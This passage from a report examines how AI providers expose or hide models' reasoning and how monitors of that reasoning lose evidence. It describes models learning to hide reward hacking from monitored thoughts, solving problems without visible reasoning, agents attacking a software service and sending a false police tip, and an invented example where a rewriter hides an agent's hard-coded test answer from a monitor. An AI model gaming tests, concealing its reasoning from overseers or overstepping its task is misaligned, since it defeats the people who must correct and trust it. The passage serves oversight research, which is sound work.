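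## What deployed systems show and what records they keep

To measure what a rewrite has removed, a developer needs the original trace. Developers who build on the leading commercial models usually can't get it, because the companies that run those models release at most a summary.

### What customers receive

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers' programs call their models through an application programming interface (API). According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, and on the newest models they get an empty field if they don't. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide to GPT-5.5 and related models. Google's API returns "thought" steps, each with an encrypted signature and an optional summary, according to the Korean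 edition of its guide, *Gemini가 생각 중*. The Japanese edition, *Gemini が考えています*, explains that the summary may be missing if the request was simple, the customer turned summaries off, or the thought is an image.

Anthropic has a second model summarize the reasoning. The customer may see the summary while the first model is still reasoning, but that model never receives it, so the summary can't affect the answer. OpenAI offers "summarizers" that give more or less detail, but doesn't say in its guide whether they are separate models. Google's description of thought steps also doesn't specify what writes the summaries.

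A summary resembles after-the-fact rewriting, but the guides don't describe a verifier that rejects summaries or a loop that rewrites them until they pass. The evidence on such loops therefore doesn't apply directly to summaries.

Summaries can keep some abandoned ideas. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions that the model considered adding a hint of the city's charm, which it left out of the answer. One example chosen by the provider is not enough to tell how often this happens. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, so customers can see how much text they are missing. In another example, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning.

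Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host the company's open-weight models can return this text, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". This is one reason outside researchers often study open-weight models.

### What a scaffold can do without the original

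All three companies can also send the customer an encrypted form of the reasoning, which the customer's program returns with its next request. Anthropic's server decrypts it and ignores any text the program has written into an empty thinking field, so the agent continues from its original reasoning even if its user has read only a summary. Hristov's agents, by contrast, continued from the condensed version.

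Under this arrangement, the verifier in a customer's scaffold can read the summary, the visible response and the actions, but not the original trace. The scaffold can still regenerate the response by making a new request, but it can't repair a sentence in the hidden reasoning because it can't read or replace it.

Anthropic's API now also checks the text around the reasoning. *Preserved thinking* explains that each block of reasoning must come back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. If a scaffold deletes a failed attempt or rewords an instruction but keeps a later block of reasoning, the API returns an error. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model then continues without it. Adding a verifier's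 feedback as a new message should still work because it leaves the earlier messages unchanged.

Customers can't reliably get around these limits by asking a model to include its reasoning in its answer. Several Claude models may refuse such a request, and the earlier comparison of visible and internal reasoning found that models disclose less in text they write for a reader.

### Who reads the original

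OpenAI has published the clearest evidence that its own monitors read more than a summary. It describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence. This monitoring analyses agents' reasoning steps and provides signals in training and deployment. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's evaluators looked in the chain of thought for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages of the card that describe a monitor that received only the inputs and the chain of thought.

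These tests almost certainly used the original text, since a summary could have dropped the passages the evaluators were counting. But these documents don't settle whether a monitor reads the original reasoning behind every customer's request.

Google's evidence comes from a small training experiment, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. It is described in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. At the start, 11.2% of reward hacks went unmentioned in the thoughts, and by the end 36.4% did. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the thoughts fell by 61%. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google's researchers must have had access to the thoughts to count these terms, but the experiment doesn't show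 whether Google monitors the thoughts of deployed models. The results agree with Baker and colleagues' finding that a penalty on stated intent can teach a model to hack without stating its intent.

Anthropic's server has to decrypt the reasoning before the model can use it, so Anthropic could run a monitor on the original. Its developer guides don't show that it does.

### Original traces are becoming less informative

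Even a monitor with full access may find less in a new model's reasoning than in an older one's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests that AISI, a UK institute, ran on frontier models before release. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only those that would take the student about 6 minutes. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

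*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this result with a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long a task takes a human when the model, without written reasoning, succeeds at it half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted, as their median forecast, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so Astra is well ahead of that forecast.

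AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI presumably needed the reasoning itself to judge texts of that length, so some outside evaluators may see more than customers do. The result applies only to models explicitly told to omit something, and AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

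Newer models don't always have more of this kind of control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't yet exist.

OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve its reasoning without written steps, so a developer can't predict this ability from the model's size alone. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to the system card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

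This trend changes the baseline for judging a rewrite. In the earlier invented example, an agent took 100 shortcuts in 1,000 runs and admitted 80 of them, and a rewriter deleted seven of every eight admissions. Suppose a newer agent also takes 100 shortcuts but admits only 40. The same rewriter would delete 35 admissions and leave 5, so a monitor of the traces would lose 35 detections instead of 70. The rewriter would look half as harmful, although it still deletes the same share of admissions.

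A developer could also make the opposite mistake by comparing the new agent's rewritten traces with the old agent's originals. Detections would fall from 80 to 5, and the developer might blame the rewriter for all 75 missing detections, even though the change of model caused 40 of them. A fair test therefore needs three counts from the same runs: the shortcuts in the code, those visible in the original traces and those visible in the released traces.

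A model that solves a hard problem without writing out its steps may leave a revealing gap in the logic of its original trace, so rewriters may also fill such gaps more often.

### Keeping evidence out of training and in the logs

AISI had warned in May 2026 that this kind of evidence might weaken. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

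In a summary of the report, Taylor recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they can still use these sources to validate a model's behaviour independently. Each held-out source should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers train against. For example, if training rewards a model for satisfying one chain-of-thought monitor, a second monitor with similar instructions would be a poor independent check.

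The recommendation is about training, but it also applies to a scaffold, because a retry loop selects text that passes its check. A developer could keep one monitor outside the loop, give it the original trace, and never send its verdict to the agent or the rewriter. Fine-tuning the agent on the accepted traces would weaken this protection.

Taylor also recommends that developers report which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". A developer who has shown that a monitor works on one model's rewritten traces would therefore need to repeat the test when the scaffold switches to another model.

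The recommendation is that logs be sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes several incidents from 2026 that show why. OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and independent researchers discovered this only later. Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. An investigator with only a tidied account of such a run would have little evidence of the agent's intent.

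### Stating what a monitor read

Someone who reads a claim about oversight also needs to know which text it concerns. Under the reporting standard that Li and colleagues proposed in November 2026, every such claim comes with a "licensing statement" that specifies the property claimed, the level of access and the artifact examined. They distinguish four levels of access:

- **Tier I** is the model's internal computation, such as its activations.
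- **Tier II** is the raw reasoning trace.
- **Tier III** is a processed trace, such as a provider's summary.
- **Tier IV** is the explanation in a product's interface or a report.

The statement also lists the links between the model's computation, the trace, the output and the monitor's verdict. Researchers mark each link as supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is "not licensed" if it depends on a link that a test failed to support. It is "conditionally licensed" if it depends on an assumed link but no unsupported ones, and the researchers should then explain how to test the assumption.

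Li and colleagues give the example of a university that audits a tutoring assistant for undue deference to experts. Their evidence would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by this deference in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The tiers don't fully describe a scaffold's output. Text that a rewriter has changed belongs in Tier III, but a regenerated trace is raw text and belongs in Tier II, even though the scaffold released it only because it passed a check. Readers also need to know about the rejected attempts. The invented record below adds them for the coding agent that hard-coded 366.

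| Entry | Text | Verdict and reason | What the scaffold did next | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original trace, first attempt: "I will hard-code 366 for these dates" | Checker rejects it because it mentions hard-coding | Discarded the trace and the code, and requested a new attempt | Version A, returns a fixed 366 |
| 2 | Original trace, second attempt: "I will return the expected value" | Checker rejects it because it doesn't explain the method | Had a rewriter change this sentence | Version B, returns a fixed 366 |
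| 3 | Edited trace, second attempt: "I will make sure leap years work" | Checker accepts it | Sent this text to the monitor | Version B, unchanged |
| 4 | Same text as entry 3 | Monitor, which reads only the trace, finds no shortcut | Released the edited trace and the code | Version B, unchanged |

A user would see only the sentence about leap years. An investigator can tell from the record that the agent chose a fixed value twice and that version B existed before the released sentence. The investigator can also run the same monitor on entry 2. If the monitor finds the shortcut there, the edit probably caused it to miss the shortcut in entry 4.

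The reasons for rejection are useful even to someone who never reads the traces. In entry 1, the checker objected to the mention of hard-coding, not to the code. If the same reason appeared in many runs, the developer would know that the loop was selecting for traces that don't disclose hard-coding.

The record also contains most of the information needed for a licensing statement. The target property is whether the monitor can detect hard-coding, and the artifact is an edited trace in Tier III. The agent had already written the code when the rewriter produced the sentence, so the link from the released trace to the code is unsupported, and no one may present that sentence as the reason for the code. The claim that the monitor can detect hard-coding in such traces doesn't depend on this link, but it does require a test on many edited traces with known shortcuts, and one missed shortcut already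 counts against the claim.

If the agent ran on a hosted commercial model, the developer could store only a summary and the encrypted reasoning in place of the originals in entries 1 and 2. Only the provider could decrypt that reasoning for an investigator. The encrypted reasoning is also easy to lose. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that one of Google's two APIs may attach the signature, which carries the encrypted reasoning, to a function call or to the last part of a response. A scaffold that logs only text would not keep it.

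### Reasons for restricting access

Anthropic encrypts the reasoning mainly to prevent copying. It describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it, so the API now checks the earlier messages.

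The experiments on anti-distillation rewriting support this concern, since student models learned less from altered traces than from the originals. However, encryption is only a partial defence (Smirnov, 2026, *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn’t Stop Distillation Attacks*), since customers can still train models on the answers. The risk of copying is a good reason to keep raw reasoning from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the provider's own monitors or a government evaluator, who have no need to pass it on.

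OpenAI and Anthropic also give broader reasons. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, says users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety", and Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse". The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal reasoning, because public attention might push them to "sanitize" it. A separate summary can relieve that pressure by giving users something readable while developers leave the original alone. This helps oversight only if someone with the power to act on a problem can still read the original.

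Storage cost is a weak reason to discard the original reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide, the reasoning for one response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At about four bytes per token, a 50,000-token trace takes up 200 kilobytes, and a million such traces would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Having a monitor read them would cost much more, because it would have to process 50 billion tokens, or three times as many if each run took three attempts. A developer could store everything but have the monitor read only the original trace of each accepted attempt and a sample of the rejected ones.

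Keeping good records can conflict with privacy, because a trace may repeat a customer's medical details or confidential code. On several recent models, Anthropic restricts the use of a block of reasoning to the account that created it and linked accounts, so that a leaked transcript doesn't expose its contents. OpenAI lets some organisations choose "zero data retention", which means the customer's program has to keep the encrypted reasoning between requests. Investigators might then need the customer to supply its copy and the provider to decrypt it.

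According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, these two models, which are among its most capable, have a 30-day retention period and no zero-retention option. Thirty days would help with an incident noticed quickly, but perhaps not with one like the RubyGems attack, which became known long after it happened. A developer could delete the traces on schedule and keep the verdicts, the number of attempts and a note of each edit for longer. Those entries reveal less about customers, as long as the reasons for rejection don't quote the rejected text.
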